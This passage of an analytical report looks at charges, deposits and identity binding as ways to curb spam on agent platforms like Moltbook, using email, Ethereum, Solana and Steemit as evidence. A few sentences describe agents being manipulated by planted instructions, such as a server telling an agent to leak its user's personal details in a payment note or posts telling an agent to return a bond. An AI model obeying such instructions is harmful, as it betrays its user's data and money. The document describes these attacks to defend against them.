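The second calculation started from the total volume of mail. In mid-2004, people sent about 25 billion legitimate emails a day and spammers sent about 47 billion. Cutting spam to 1% of legitimate mail would leave 250 million messages a day. If spammers controlled a million hijacked machines, each machine would have to be limited to 250 messages a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds to solve. Spammers could plausibly have controlled that many machines. One virus, MyDoom, had infected one in 85 customers of a large British internet provider, and at that rate it would have reached three million machines worldwide. An infected machine that solved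 puzzles in the background would also be very hard to notice.

The average machine sent about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, which Laurie and Clayton assumed would be exempt. A limit of 2,000 messages a day is 33 times that. But spammers would buy fast machines, which solved even the best-designed puzzles about four times faster than slow ones, so the margin is about 8. Hijacked machines would be a mix of fast and slow, so the margin for them is 250/60, or about 4. With a 346-second puzzle, the average honest machine would spend nearly six hours a day solving puzzles to send its mail.

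Many honest senders are also far from average. Laurie and Clayton looked at one weekday's logs for about 50,000 customers of the same provider:

| Assumption about spammers | Limit per machine per day | Puzzle | Margin over average honest use | Honest senders affected, by daily volume | Honest senders affected, by hourly volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They buy machines and earn 0.1 cents a message | 2,000 | 43.2 seconds | 8 | 0.62% | 5% |
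| They hijack a million machines, and spam must fall to 1% of legitimate mail | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 | 1.56% | 13% |

The hourly figures are worse because a spammer's machine could run day and night, while many people switched on their computers, sent all their mail at once and switched them off again.

A uniform puzzle can separate spammers from honest senders only by how much each machine sends. This works well against one machine that sends millions of messages, but if a spammer spreads the work over a million machines, each sends only about as much as a fairly busy office. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the scheme would need a gap of "many orders of magnitude" between the two groups' sending volumes per machine.

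The second calculation depends on the 1% target, which is admittedly arbitrary. The best commercial filters of the time already held spam to 6% of legitimate mail. If the puzzle only had to match that, the limit would be 1,500 messages a day, the puzzle would take 58 seconds and the margin would be 25. But there would be little reason to rebuild the email system just to match existing filters.

### Charging by the sender's record

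Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted most of this argument but not the assumption that every sender has to solve the same puzzle. In their scheme, a new sender starts with a 350-second puzzle. After 14 messages without any sign of spam, the puzzle drops to 10 seconds. If a filter flags a message as spam, the sender goes back to 350 seconds for the next 14 messages.

Liu and Camp simulated this with a filter that caught 99% of spam and wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages. Spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per message, and honest senders spent 52. Liu and Camp considered 52 seconds acceptable because, in the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, a puzzle of about 50 seconds would have stopped only around 1% of legitimate activity.

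The filter can miss much of the spam and still slow spammers down. In a variant with puzzles of 370 and 20 seconds and a penalty lasting ten messages, spammers averaged 348 seconds when the filter caught 60% of their messages, because they send so many that they are soon flagged again.

False alarms are more of a problem. With puzzles that took 10 seconds normally and 350 seconds under a ten-message penalty, honest senders averaged 10 seconds per message if the filter never flagged them wrongly, but 42 seconds if it did so 1% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the last ten messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, and each message sent under penalty takes 340 seconds longer. The filter's mistakes therefore account for about three quarters of the time honest senders spend on puzzles. By the same arithmetic, a false alarm rate of 5% would raise their average to nearly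 two and a half minutes.

This scheme is a built-in rule that depends on moderation, since a filter has to judge which messages are spam. A platform with a filter this good could delete what it catches. The puzzle still helps because it makes the spam that gets through slow to send. It also removes the benefit of returning under a new name, since the spammer faces the same 350-second puzzle as before.

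The drawback is that every newcomer starts under suspicion. That was reasonable for email, where more than 95% of mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious, according to figures that Liu and Camp cite from the security firm CipherTrust. It would be much harsher on a platform where most newcomers are honest. A hijacked machine whose owner has a good record can also send spam at the low rate until a filter catches it.

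### The attention bond

Another way to charge senders unequally is to let the recipient decide afterwards who pays. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) call their version an "Attention Bond" in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*. Each recipient sets a price, and a stranger's message is delivered only if the stranger puts up that amount as a bond. After reading the message, the recipient can return the bond or keep it. Senders the recipient already knows go on a list and don't need a bond.

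If the bond is φ and recipients keep it with probability p, a message costs the sender pφ on average. With a 10-cent bond, a sender whose recipients keep 2% of the bonds pays 0.2 cents per message, and a spammer whose recipients keep 95% pays 9.5 cents. The spammer therefore pays nearly 50 times as much per message, and no one has to define spam in advance.

Unlike the bond, a flat charge falls equally on a scam and on a note from a stranger who has spotted a mistake in your work. It is more likely to deter the stranger, who gains nothing from writing. The bond also uses the fact that senders know what is in a message before recipients do. A sender who expects a message to be welcome risks little by posting the bond.

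The bond can even do better than a perfect filter, meaning a free one that blocks exactly the messages the recipient would rather not read. Suppose a message is worth 20 cents to the sender and 2 cents to the recipient, but takes 5 cents' worth of the recipient's time to read. The filter blocks it because the recipient would lose 3 cents, even though the two of them together would gain 17. If the sender instead puts up a 10-cent bond and the recipient keeps it, the recipient ends up 7 cents ahead and the sender 10. The filter does better when the sender's gain is small compared with the recipient's loss.

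The model also shows how recipients can abuse the bond. Suppose that messages are worth between 0 and 20 cents to their senders, with every value equally likely, that the average message is still worth 2 cents to the recipient, and that sending is free. The bond that gives the greatest total benefit is 3 cents, the average message's net cost to the recipient. But a recipient who keeps every bond earns the most by asking for 11.5 cents, which deters 57.5% of messages instead of 15%, including many that would have been worth sending. Loder and colleagues acknowledge that a government tax would do better in a case like this, though they find that the bond usually does better once recipients differ in what they want to read. Recipients might also pretend to be interested in a subject to attract bonds and keep them.

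Loder and colleagues suggest several reasons why people might return bonds anyway. A returned bond tells the sender that further messages are welcome, and recipients known for returning bonds will hear from more people worth hearing from. Senders with limited time may also prefer recipients who ask for less. These reasons are plausible, but the paper has no data on how people would behave. The closest evidence it cites is a 2003 experiment with email stamps by Kraut and colleagues. Senders who had to pay sent fewer messages and chose their recipients more carefully, but recipients didn't take the postage as a sign that a message was worth reading.

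*Attention Bonds* (2008), a post on John Levine's blog about email policy, argues that the idea is impractical. Once email carries real money, criminals can set up fake banks that confirm bonds and never pay them, or trick people into writing to them and keep the bonds. A two-dollar bond would be trivial for an American but a large part of a week's spare income for someone in a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal. The payments would also be very hard to process. PayPal then handled about 500,000 payments a day, and Levine estimated that requiring a bond for even one email in a hundred would generate around a thousand times that number.

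Levine also points out that bonds only work if the system can reliably identify who sent a message. If it can do that, it can track senders' reputations directly and may not need the bonds.

### Agents that can pay

Some of these objections are weaker for agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that very small payments have repeatedly failed to catch on among internet users. Deciding whether an article is worth half a cent takes more effort than half a cent is worth. An agent can make this decision quickly, and its operator can set a spending policy once instead of approving each payment.

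Card networks still can't handle such payments. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the standard online rate of one card processor, Stripe, as 2.9% plus 30 cents, which would take nearly all of a 31-cent payment. The main alternative is x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. It is named after status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers included early on but which never came into general use. *Towards Multi-Agent Economies* (2025) describes how it works. An agent asks a server for something without paying, and the server replies with code 402 and the payment details. The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, which also serves as permission. Most of these payments use stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to the dollar.

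Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business AWS already let website owners charge agents for each request, according to *Bajillion* (2026). The paper covers how to handle payments as small as $0.000001, where recording a payment can cost more than the payment is worth. It reports that recent systems can order about a million transactions a second, or roughly ten a day for everyone on Earth. Levine's objection about volume is therefore much weaker than it was in 2008.

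However, these systems mostly charge agents for reading, to replace the advertising revenue that websites lose when agents visit instead of people. The same technique could be used to charge for posting, since a server can demand payment before accepting a post as easily as before delivering a page. The closest example of a posting charge is Agent Arena's fee for each search or review. There is still little evidence on whether such charges reduce spam among agents.

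Wallets also bring new risks. *Hardening x402* (2026) argues that an agent needs firm limits on how much it may pay, whom it may pay, and what information it may attach. A dishonest server can tell the agent to put its user's personal details in a payment description, and the agent may comply because no policy forbids it.

Spammers got around puzzles by stealing computing time, and they could get around charges by stealing wallets or access to paid accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found API keys and login tokens, which can give such access, in Moltbook's public posts. A charge doesn't deter a spammer who pays it with someone else's money, at least until the owner notices. However, an owner is more likely to notice missing money than a slightly slower computer, and a spending limit caps the loss.

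### What an agent's attention is worth

Spam takes up people's time. If someone earns $20 an hour and spends five seconds on a message, that time is worth about 2.8 cents. Reading is much cheaper for agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) found that the median conversational post on Moltbook was 630 characters long, or about 160 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an agent can read that post for 0.016 cents, less than a hundredth of the value of the person's five seconds.

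If 100 agents read the post, a charge equal to their total reading cost would be 1.6 cents. This wouldn't stop a spammer who earned 10 cents from each post. That would be fine if the spammer were selling something useful, because the post would be worth more than it cost everyone else. But if the 10 cents came from fraud, it would be someone else's loss, which the reading cost doesn't include. Reading cost is therefore a poor measure of harm when readers can be tricked into paying or obeying.

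The same problem affects attention bonds. An agent could decide whether to return each bond, which would spare its operator much of the inconvenience. But it would have to read the message first, and the message could contain instructions to return the bond. This is a realistic worry, because *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* found 9,247 posts that matched known patterns for planting instructions in front of other agents. An operator could also tell an agent to keep every bond it receives. Loder and colleagues treat a message to many people as separate messages, so a public post with 100 readers would need 100 bonds.

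### The gap between honest and abusive use on an agent platform

Laurie and Clayton's second calculation can be reduced to a short formula. Suppose that a platform has A honest agents, each on its own machine and each making q posts a day, and that it wants spam to be no more than a share S of honest posts. The spammer may then make S × A × q posts in total. Spread over N hijacked machines, this is S × A × q / N posts each. Dividing by q gives the margin over average honest use:

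margin = S × A / N

How often honest agents post cancels out, and what matters is how many honest machines there are for each hijacked one. For email, 0.01 × 260 million / 1 million gives 2.6. (Laurie and Clayton's figure is about 4 because they exempted mailing lists.)

Moltbook is much smaller than email. Suppose 10,000 honest agents each post once a day, which would match the October volume that De Marzo and colleagues report. With the same 1% target, the margin is 100/N against an attacker with N machines. Only 25 machines would reduce it to 4, the level at which Laurie and Clayton judged the scheme unworkable for email.

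If the spammers buy their machines, the result depends on how many readers each post has. Assume, as for email, that a machine must bring in $2 a day, that reaching one reader is worth 0.1 cents, and that spammers' machines solve puzzles four times faster than honest users' machines. Nobody knows what reaching an agent is worth, so the 0.1 cents serves only to make agent platforms comparable with email.

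| Case | Limit per machine per day | Puzzle | Margin over average honest use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, bought machines | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 8 |
| Email, a million hijacked machines | 250 | 346 seconds | 4 |
| Agent platform, bought machines, one reader per post | 2,000 | 43 seconds | 500 |
| Agent platform, bought machines, 100 readers per post | 20 | 72 minutes | 5 |
| Agent platform, 25 hijacked machines | 4 | 6 hours | 4 |
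| Agent platform, 1,000 hijacked machines | 0.1 | 10 days | 0.1 |

Agents post much less often than people send email, which helps a great deal in the third row. But if each post has 100 readers, it is worth 100 times as much to the spammer, and nearly all of that advantage disappears. A small platform is also in a far worse position against hijacked machines than email was. However, many agents run all day, so they can work on a puzzle between visits, and the hourly limits that affected up to 13% of email senders would matter less.

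As with email, averages hide the heaviest users. In an early sample of Moltbook accounts, *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that 67.6% of those that had posted had done so only once, and 1.5% had posted more than ten times. A charge would hardly affect most of these accounts. But Ayan found that over 61 days the top 1% of agents made 31.7% of all posts, or about 400 each, which is between six and seven a day. A limit of 20 posts a day would not restrict most of them, but a limit of four would. Comments are harder to limit, because the honest but prolific eudaemon_0 averaged 566 a day, and a puzzle that held every account to 20 would have blocked almost all of them.

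These figures also depend on what counts as abuse. About 10% of the posts in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data carry a spam flag. The Observatory Archive counts 14.3% as spam because the same agent used the same title more than once. Ayan classes 62.8% of posts as transactions, most of them short lines of code that claim units of a digital token, which a program outside Moltbook then credits to the agent. Such posts made up 96% of all posts on February 9. They serve a purpose for the agents that post them, even though they are clutter to anyone looking for conversation.

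A money charge would avoid this question, because agents would keep claiming tokens only while the tokens were worth more than the charge. It also wouldn't depend on the margins in the table. A puzzle uses machine time, and every machine has the same amount per day, so a puzzle separates users by volume, whereas a price separates them by how much they gain from each post.

Honest agents on a site like Moltbook earn no money from posting. A charge has to be at least 10 cents a post to deter a spammer who earns 10 cents a post. At that rate, an honest agent that posted once a day would cost its operator $3 a month, and one that posted at every 30-minute heartbeat would cost $144. At the 0.2 cents that stopped the flood in the earlier example, the same agents would cost 6 cents and $2.88. Many operators might accept the lower charge, but few would pay the higher one for an agent that chats with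 other agents. The platform could give every account one free post a day and charge only for the rest. Most honest agents would then pay nothing, but like any quota per account, this would favour operators with many accounts.

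## Transaction fees, deposits and posting rewards on blockchains

Blockchains test charging for each act on a larger scale. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, keep and check together, and nearly every transaction carries a fee. Much of the traffic comes from software. Anyone can open an account for free by generating a pair of cryptographic keys, and no moderator can delete a transaction once the nodes have accepted it. Blockchains therefore have to rely almost entirely on fees and other built-in rules to limit abuse.

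The comparison with agent platforms is closest for flooding. Spam on a blockchain does most of its damage by using up computing capacity, and nobody has to read it, whereas spam on a discussion site can also do harm through its content.

### Ethereum's price list and the 2016 attacks

Ethereum, the best-known blockchain that runs programs as well as payments, measures computation in units called gas and charges a fixed amount of gas for each operation. According to ethereum.org's guide *Gas and fees*, putting a number into short-term memory costs 3 gas, a simple payment costs 21,000, and writing to a new storage slot costs 22,100. The sender pays for the gas in ether, Ethereum's currency, even if the transaction fails. The sender also sets a gas limit, and a program that reaches it stops, so an endless loop can't freeze the network.

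Charging for each operation protects the network only if the prices match the work that each operation causes. In September 2016 an attacker exploited EXTCODESIZE, an operation that looks up the length of another program. It cost only 20 gas but made every node read from its disk. *Transaction spam attack* (Buterin, 2016) described how the attacker used it to force about 50,000 disk reads. Nodes needed 20 to 60 seconds to check each affected block (a batch of transactions added to the record together), and the network produced blocks at a third to a half of its normal rate. The reads used about a million gas. At 20 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether), they cost the attacker 0.02 ether, or about 25 cents at the time.

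The first remedy, shrinking the blocks by about two thirds, limited honest users as much as the attacker. The attacker also moved on to other cheap operations. Destroying a program cost nothing, and according to ethos.dev, the attacker used this to create empty accounts that every node then had to store. Swende (2016) acknowledged in *Announcement of imminent hard fork for EIP150 gas cost changes* that by mid-October many users were struggling to get transactions accepted at all.

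The repricing took effect on October 18, almost four weeks after the first attack. *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016) raised the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 gas to 700 and the price of destroying a program from nothing to 5,000. With this change, 50,000 EXTCODESIZE lookups would take 35 million gas, more than six times the recommended size of a block. Swende also announced a second update to delete the empty accounts. So even without moderators, people had to agree on a clean-up afterwards, though they carried it out by changing the rules for everyone.

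The new prices soon became too low, because each lookup took more work as Ethereum grew. In October 2019 security researchers reported an attack in which 10 million gas of EXTCODESIZE calls, at 700 gas each, kept Geth, a widely used node program, busy for about 38 seconds. Swende and Szilagyi (2021) officially disclosed the problem in *Dodging a bullet* only in May 2021, after an update had raised the price of the first read of an account in each transaction and faster storage had reduced the work nodes did for each read. Together, these changes cut the time for a 25-million-gas attack from 14.3 seconds to 0.3.

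The developers considered an extra charge for every lookup that found nothing, but abandoned the idea. A node has to do the lookup before it can tell whether the charge applies, so an attacker could arrange to run out of gas at that point and avoid the charge after the node had done the work.

An agent platform that charged a flat price per post would be open to the kind of attack Ethereum suffered in 2016. A short post could make a hundred agents fetch and read a long document, and its price would not reflect that work.

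### A fee that rises with demand

Since August 2021 Ethereum has also adjusted the price of gas automatically. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP 1559*, proposed a "base fee" per unit of gas that every transaction has to pay and that changes with each block. If b is the current base fee, g is the gas that the block used and T is the target, the next base fee is

b × (1 + (g − T) / 8T)

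*Gas and fees* works through an example with a limit of 60 million gas per block and a target of half that, 30 million. A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, and an empty one lowers it by 12.5%. A block that uses 45 million gas is halfway between the target and the limit, so it raises the fee by 6.25%, from 0.1 gwei to 0.10625 gwei. Six full blocks in a row roughly double the fee. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so a flood of transactions that filled every block for 20 minutes would make the fee about 100,000 times higher.

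The same rule could set a posting charge. Suppose a site about as busy as Moltbook in October aims for 7 posts a minute, accepts at most 14, and adjusts its charge every minute, starting at 0.01 cents a post. An operator who posts the maximum every minute would pay about $13 for the 840 posts in the first hour and about $15,000 for the same number in the second. The cap matters as much as the charge, because without it a burst would be over before the charge had time to rise. At 14 posts a minute, the site would have taken almost six hours to accept the 4,999 posts that reached Moltbook within one minute in January.

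But the charge would rise for honest agents too, and those that earn nothing from posting would leave long before the fee stopped a spammer. Under such a fee, scarce space goes to whoever will pay the most. That makes sense for a financial network, where a trade worth more to its sender usually deserves to go first, but it is a poor way to choose what appears on a discussion site.

Ethereum destroys the base fee instead of paying it to the block producer. Buterin and colleagues wanted to prevent block producers from manipulating the fee to collect more from users. An agent platform's owner who kept the posting charges would have a similar conflict of interest, because a flood of posts would bring in money.

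### Solana's flat fee and its outages

Solana is a faster blockchain designed to keep fees very low. Its base fee is 5,000 lamports per signature, however much computation a transaction needs (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Why Does My Transaction Fail?*). A billion lamports make one SOL, Solana's currency, so at $100 per SOL the fee is a twentieth of a cent.

On April 30, 2022, bots sent Solana about 6 million transactions a second, and the network stopped for seven hours. The bots were competing for new NFTs (digital collectibles) sold at a fixed price to whoever asked first, and each bot could improve its chances by sending more transactions. The Solana Foundation's *04-30-22 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report and Mitigation* (2022) reports no sign of a deliberate attack. Solana charges its small fee only for transactions that get into a block, and far more arrived than it could process,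 so the bots paid no fee for most of them.

A similar race, for a new token, had stopped the network for 17 hours in September 2021. These were the only two of Solana's seven outages that came from spam, according to Helius' *A Complete History of Solana Outages*. (Helius sells Solana infrastructure. It blames software bugs for the other five.)

Solana's developers responded by adopting a new networking protocol that let nodes limit the traffic from each source. They also began to allocate capacity by stake, the amount of SOL that a node's operator and backers have committed to it. A node with 0.5% of the stake can send at least 0.5% of the traffic, so an operator gains nothing by splitting one node into a thousand. Senders could also add a priority fee to go ahead of others. This fee rises when many senders compete for the same account, such as the one selling the NFTs. The Solana Foundation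 compared it to "neighborhood fees". On an agent platform, the equivalent would be a charge that rises in one crowded submolt and stays low elsewhere.

The makers of the NFT-selling program added their own charge of 0.01 SOL, 2,000 times the base fee, for attempts that failed in certain ways, such as trying to buy before the sale opened or after everything had sold. Helius reports that bots lost over 426 SOL within a few days, which amounts to more than 42,000 failed attempts, and that the spam then stopped. The charge fell mainly on bots because it applied to mistakes that they made constantly and people rarely made. The program could also detect these mistakes without judging anyone's intentions. The seller could instead have removed the race to buy by starting with a high price and lowering it until the NFTs sold.

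Solana has been more stable since then. EconoTimes' *Solana Avoids Major Outage as Validator Stake Remains Concentrated* (2026) cites Fidelity research that found no report of a major outage since February 2024. But the wasteful transactions continued. Zheng and colleagues examined 2.9 billion transactions from August 2023 to July 2024, excluding the votes that nodes send one another, and found that 52% had failed. For transactions sent by bots, the failure rate was 58%. The failure rate on Ethereum is usually between 1% and 3%.

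### Bots that can afford to fail

A bot can make money even if most of its attempts fail. Many of these bots do arbitrage, buying a token on one exchange and selling it for slightly more on another. On many fast networks they can't see other people's trades until the block is complete, so they send a stream of transactions that check prices and trade only if there is a gap. The profit from placing a transaction at the right point in a block is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

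In 2025, Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* measured bot spam on several rollups, which are cheaper networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. On OP Mainnet, one of these rollups, spam bots used about 57% of the gas and paid about 9% of the fees. Flashbots also followed a bot on another rollup, Base, that made 12 cents from a successful trade and paid 2 cents for it. The bot sent about 350 unsuccessful transactions for each success, so it profited only if each failure cost less than 0.03 cents.

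Adding capacity didn't help much. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Base's throughput rose by 11 million gas a second, and bots used almost all of the increase. Flashbots also found that two operators sent more than 80% of the spam on Base, using many different programs.

Flashbots designs auctions for MEV and recommends one as the solution, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious. Still, its definition of spam is reasonable. It counts a transaction as spam if the transaction checks prices on exchanges at least four times and moves no tokens. Flashbots points out that a bot could avoid this definition by transferring a trivial amount. Bots would have a reason to do so if a platform charged extra for transactions that met the definition.

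Wang, Saraf and colleagues (2026), in *Blockspace Under Pressure*, modelled how a minimum fee affects these bots. In a simple version of their model, other people's trades create an opportunity worth r at a random point in each block. Bots send S attempts, which also land at random points, and the first attempt after the opportunity appears captures it. The chance that at least one attempt comes after it is S / (S + 1). More bots join until their total winnings equal their total fees. If each attempt costs f, this gives

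r × S / (S + 1) = S × f, and therefore S = r/f − 1

For an opportunity worth $1, the results are as follows.

| Fee per attempt | Attempts per block | Total fees the bots pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cents | 999 | $1.00 |
| 1 cent | 99 | $0.99 |
| 10 cents | 9 | $0.90 |
| 50 cents | 1 | $0.50 |

When fees are low, the bots in the model spend almost as much on fees as the prize is worth, so doubling the fee roughly halves the spam. The attempts don't stop completely until the fee is as large as the prize. If posting is free, nothing in the model limits the number of attempts to win the prize.

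Base provides some evidence that minimum fees reduce spam. It introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and then raised it four times, and spam fell from 27% of all gas to about 10%. Wang and colleagues found that the gas used by spam fell by 40% after the fee was introduced and by 55% after the first increase, while other activity grew. It rose by 104% and 48% after the next two increases, possibly because volatile prices created more opportunities for arbitrage, and fell by 20% after the last. On Arbitrum, another rollup, spam fell by 23% after the minimum fee doubled, but other activity also fell, by 16%. These figures compare one period with another, and much else was changing in the markets, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

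After an upgrade called Fusaka reduced fees on Ethereum itself on December 3, 2025, a fraud called address poisoning became much more common. The attacker creates an account whose address begins and ends with the same characters as one the victim has paid before, then sends the victim a tiny amount of money from it. The victim may later copy this address from a list of recent transactions and pay the attacker by mistake. Coin Metrics' *Ethereum’s Post‑Fusaka Activity Surge* estimates that tiny transfers of this type rose from 3–5% of Ethereum's transactions to 10–15%. One attacker sent almost 3 million of them, worth $5,175 in total.

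Victims of address poisoning on Ethereum lost more than $63 million in just over two months, compared with $4.9 million in a similar earlier period, according to Andrey Sergeenkov's analysis, reported in The Defiant's *Fusaka Upgrade Fuels Record Address Poisoning on Ethereum*. A single theft accounted for $50 million of the later total. Without it, losses rose to about $13 million.

A fee stops only acts whose average value to the sender, over many attempts, is less than the fee. If one transfer in 100 million leads to a $50 million theft, each transfer is worth an average of 50 cents to the attacker. A fee of a few cents would stop an ordinary advertiser but leave this attacker with most of the profit.

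### Deposits that software can take away

Everyone pays the same fee, but only those who break a rule lose money from a deposit. Ethereum relies on deposits to keep its validators, the operators who propose and approve blocks, honest. Each validator puts up at least 32 ether. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same position in the record, or casts two contradictory votes, anyone can submit the two signed messages as evidence. The software checks the signatures, removes the validator and automatically takes part of its deposit, which is called slashing.

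The penalty for breaking the rules depends on how many other validators break them at about the same time. A validator that does so alone loses a small part of its deposit. If validators holding a third of all deposits do so within a few weeks of one another, they lose their entire deposits. The rule is aimed at coordinated attacks, but nobody has to prove that the validators coordinated. The same rule would be dangerous on an agent platform, where thousands of honest agents may run on the same model and make the same mistake on the same day.

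Slashing also can't take intent into account. In September 2022, a Solana validator produced duplicate blocks because its main and backup machines were running under the same identity. On Ethereum, the operator would lose part of the deposit for an accident like this, since the two signatures look exactly like an attacker's.

Developers in the Ethereum community have applied the same idea to messages. Their scheme, the rate-limiting nullifier, enforces a quota on anonymous senders. To join, a sender puts up a deposit tied to a secret number. In each time period, the sender's program uses the secret to generate a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Each message has to include one point on the line, determined by the message's text. One point doesn't reveal the secret, because countless lines pass through it, but two points determine the line and therefore the secret.

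Suppose the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 for each step to the right. The first message has position 2, so its point is (2, 13). If the sender posts again in the same period, with position 5, the second point is (5, 22). Anyone can now work out that the slope is (22 − 13) / (5 − 2), or 3, and that the secret is 13 − 3 × 2, or 7. Whoever has the secret can remove the sender and claim some or all of the deposit. The real scheme uses much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that makes guessing the secret impractical. Each message also carries a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that the point lies on some registered sender's line, which reveals nothing else, including who the sender is. To allow more than one message per period, the scheme uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

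A sender who stays within the quota pays almost nothing. At 5% interest, tying up a $5 deposit costs 0.07 cents a day. An operator can deposit $5,000 to get a thousand quotas, flood the site from a thousand identities without breaking the rule, then withdraw the money. The scheme therefore limits the number of messages per dollar on deposit but doesn't otherwise penalise spam.

Both schemes work because the offender's own messages contain the proof. Most harmful acts on a discussion site don't leave evidence of this kind.

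| Violation | Evidence | Can software prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Signing two contradictory statements | The two signatures | Yes |
| Exceeding a message quota | The points in the messages | Yes |
| Posting an exact copy | The two texts | Yes |
| Posting a reworded copy | A similarity score | Only if someone chooses a threshold |
| Running many accounts as if they were independent | Timing, style and payments | No, though the evidence may be strong |
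| Misleading readers | Facts outside the record | No |
| Colluding on prices or votes | A pattern that may have innocent explanations | No |

In the last three cases, someone has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, so confiscating the deposit is moderation. The deposit does at least ensure that the offender has something to lose.

### Steemit and the market for votes

Unlike fees, rewards encourage more of whatever the software counts, and operators will produce it as cheaply as they can. Steemit, a blogging site that opened in 2016 on its own blockchain, pays users for popular posts. Each day the software creates new tokens and divides them among posts according to the votes they receive. A vote counts for more if the voter holds more tokens, so opening extra accounts gains nothing. Voters also receive a share of the reward, as payment for finding good posts.

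*Can Social News Websites Pay for Content and Curation?* (Thelwall, 2018) examined the first posts of 925,092 new members. These posts earned about one cent on average, although one earned more than $20,000. Friendly, personal introductions did better than the useful, informative posts the site had hoped to encourage.

Users soon began to sell their votes. An author would send a bot money and a link to a post, and the bot would vote for the post without anyone reading it. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (Chao Li and Balaji Palanisamy, 2019) analysed 539 million operations on Steemit and found that over 16% of money transfers went to voters suspected of being bots. It also found a network of accounts supplying the bots.

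The reward formula made selling votes profitable. At the time, authors received about 75% of a post's reward and voters about 25%. Suppose a large holder's vote adds $100 to a post. Voting honestly earns the holder about $25. If the holder sells the vote for $70, the author still makes $5 and gets a more prominent post, while the holder makes $95. The $100 comes out of a fixed pool, which leaves less for everyone else on the site.

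In 2019 the blockchain's developers changed the split to 50% each. In the same example, an honest vote then earns $50, and an author will pay at most $50 for one, so selling can at most double the holder's income. Before the change, it could have quadrupled it. The developers evidently didn't expect a better formula to be enough, because the update also gave users a separate allowance of downvotes, which let them reduce the rewards of undeserving posts without giving up voting income. These downvotes were a form of moderation, since someone had to look at a post and decide that its votes were undeserved.

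### How outsiders made Moltbook posts into tokens

Moltbook didn't pay agents to post, but outside developers found a way to do so by letting agents claim tokens in their posts. These claims made up most of the site's early posts. The developers called their system MBC-20 and adapted it from a Bitcoin method in which people create tokens by writing short pieces of text into the blockchain. Each claim is a line of code that names the protocol, the token and the amount, such as 100 units of a token called CLAW. An operator who links the agent to a cryptocurrency wallet can withdraw the tokens to the Base blockchain and own them there.

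The creator of each token sets a maximum supply, so agents had reason to claim early and often, much like the bots competing for NFTs on Solana. But posting was free, so only Moltbook's posting limits and the value of the tokens restrained them. Ayan counted at least 29 tokens. Almost 110,000 agents, 64% of all that posted, made only these claims and related commands. Token posts peaked at 356,484 on February 9. That day, 73,750 agents posted for the first time, which suggests that operators set up many of them to claim tokens.

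Only 8% of the token posts received a comment, compared with 61% of ordinary posts. Yet token posts made up 66% of all posts even in "general", the site's largest submolt.

A built-in rule could easily catch posts that claim tokens with a code at first, because software can recognise the code without judging what it means. But the developers of the outside program that credits the tokens decide what counts as a claim, and they could accept an ordinary sentence containing a particular word instead. Agents would then have a reason to publish thousands of posts that looked like conversation. A posting charge would avoid this weakness because it would apply whatever the post said.

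The surge faded within weeks. By March, agents were publishing about as many ordinary posts as token posts each day, and most of the agents that did both had moved towards conversation. Ayan suggests that the tokens may have become less rewarding, or that operators had found other uses for their agents, but the posts alone don't show which.

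## Identity binding: tying many agents to an accountable owner

A quota or a free daily allowance limits an operator only if the platform can tell which accounts that operator runs. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one operator poses as many independent participants. The attack defeats quotas as well as votes, reviews and community reports, which all assume that each account represents a separate opinion. The usual defence is identity binding, which ties each account to something hard or expensive to duplicate, such as a verified owner or a deposit.

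### Why accounts can't prove that they are separate

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed how hard it is, on a network with no central authority, for a computer to work out how many strangers are sending it messages. The computer can test the strangers itself or let those it has already accepted vouch for others.

To show that two accounts belong to different participants, a test must set a task that one participant couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles within a time limit. The puzzles have to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with a thousand times that participant's computing power can pass as a thousand participants. Everyone also has to take the test at the same time, because an attacker who can solve the puzzles one after another can create an unlimited number of accounts. A site where agents sign up whenever they like can't meet this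 condition.

Vouching doesn't stop one attacker from holding many identities. If a newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who controls five accounts can admit any number of others. Even an attacker with one weak machine can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times. The attacker passes five members' tests under one name, then another five members' tests under a second name. With 10,000 honest members, the attacker can collect 2,000 identities that the whole network accepts, one for every five members.

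Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without an authority to certify identities, unless participants have nearly equal resources and test one another simultaneously, which isn't realistic in a large system. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended a certifying authority or gave no solution.

An agent-only platform usually has an authority, because its owner can refuse an account. But the owner sees only requests arriving over the internet and can't count the people behind them any better than Douceur's computer could, so the owner needs outside evidence. Douceur warned that designers often rely on such evidence without noticing. For example, one storage network named its machines partly by their internet addresses, so it depended on the organisations that allocate addresses. A proposed change to the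 addressing system would have removed much of the protection this gave.

### What different kinds of binding prove

A platform can tie an account to four main things, which differ in what they prove and in how much a duplicate costs.

| Binding | What it proves | Cost of a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic key | The holder of one key signed all these messages | Practically nothing |
| Social-media account | Someone controlled that account at the time of the claim | The time to open another, or the price of a ready-made one |
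| Deposit | Someone put up the money | The same sum again, though only the interest is lost if the money comes back |
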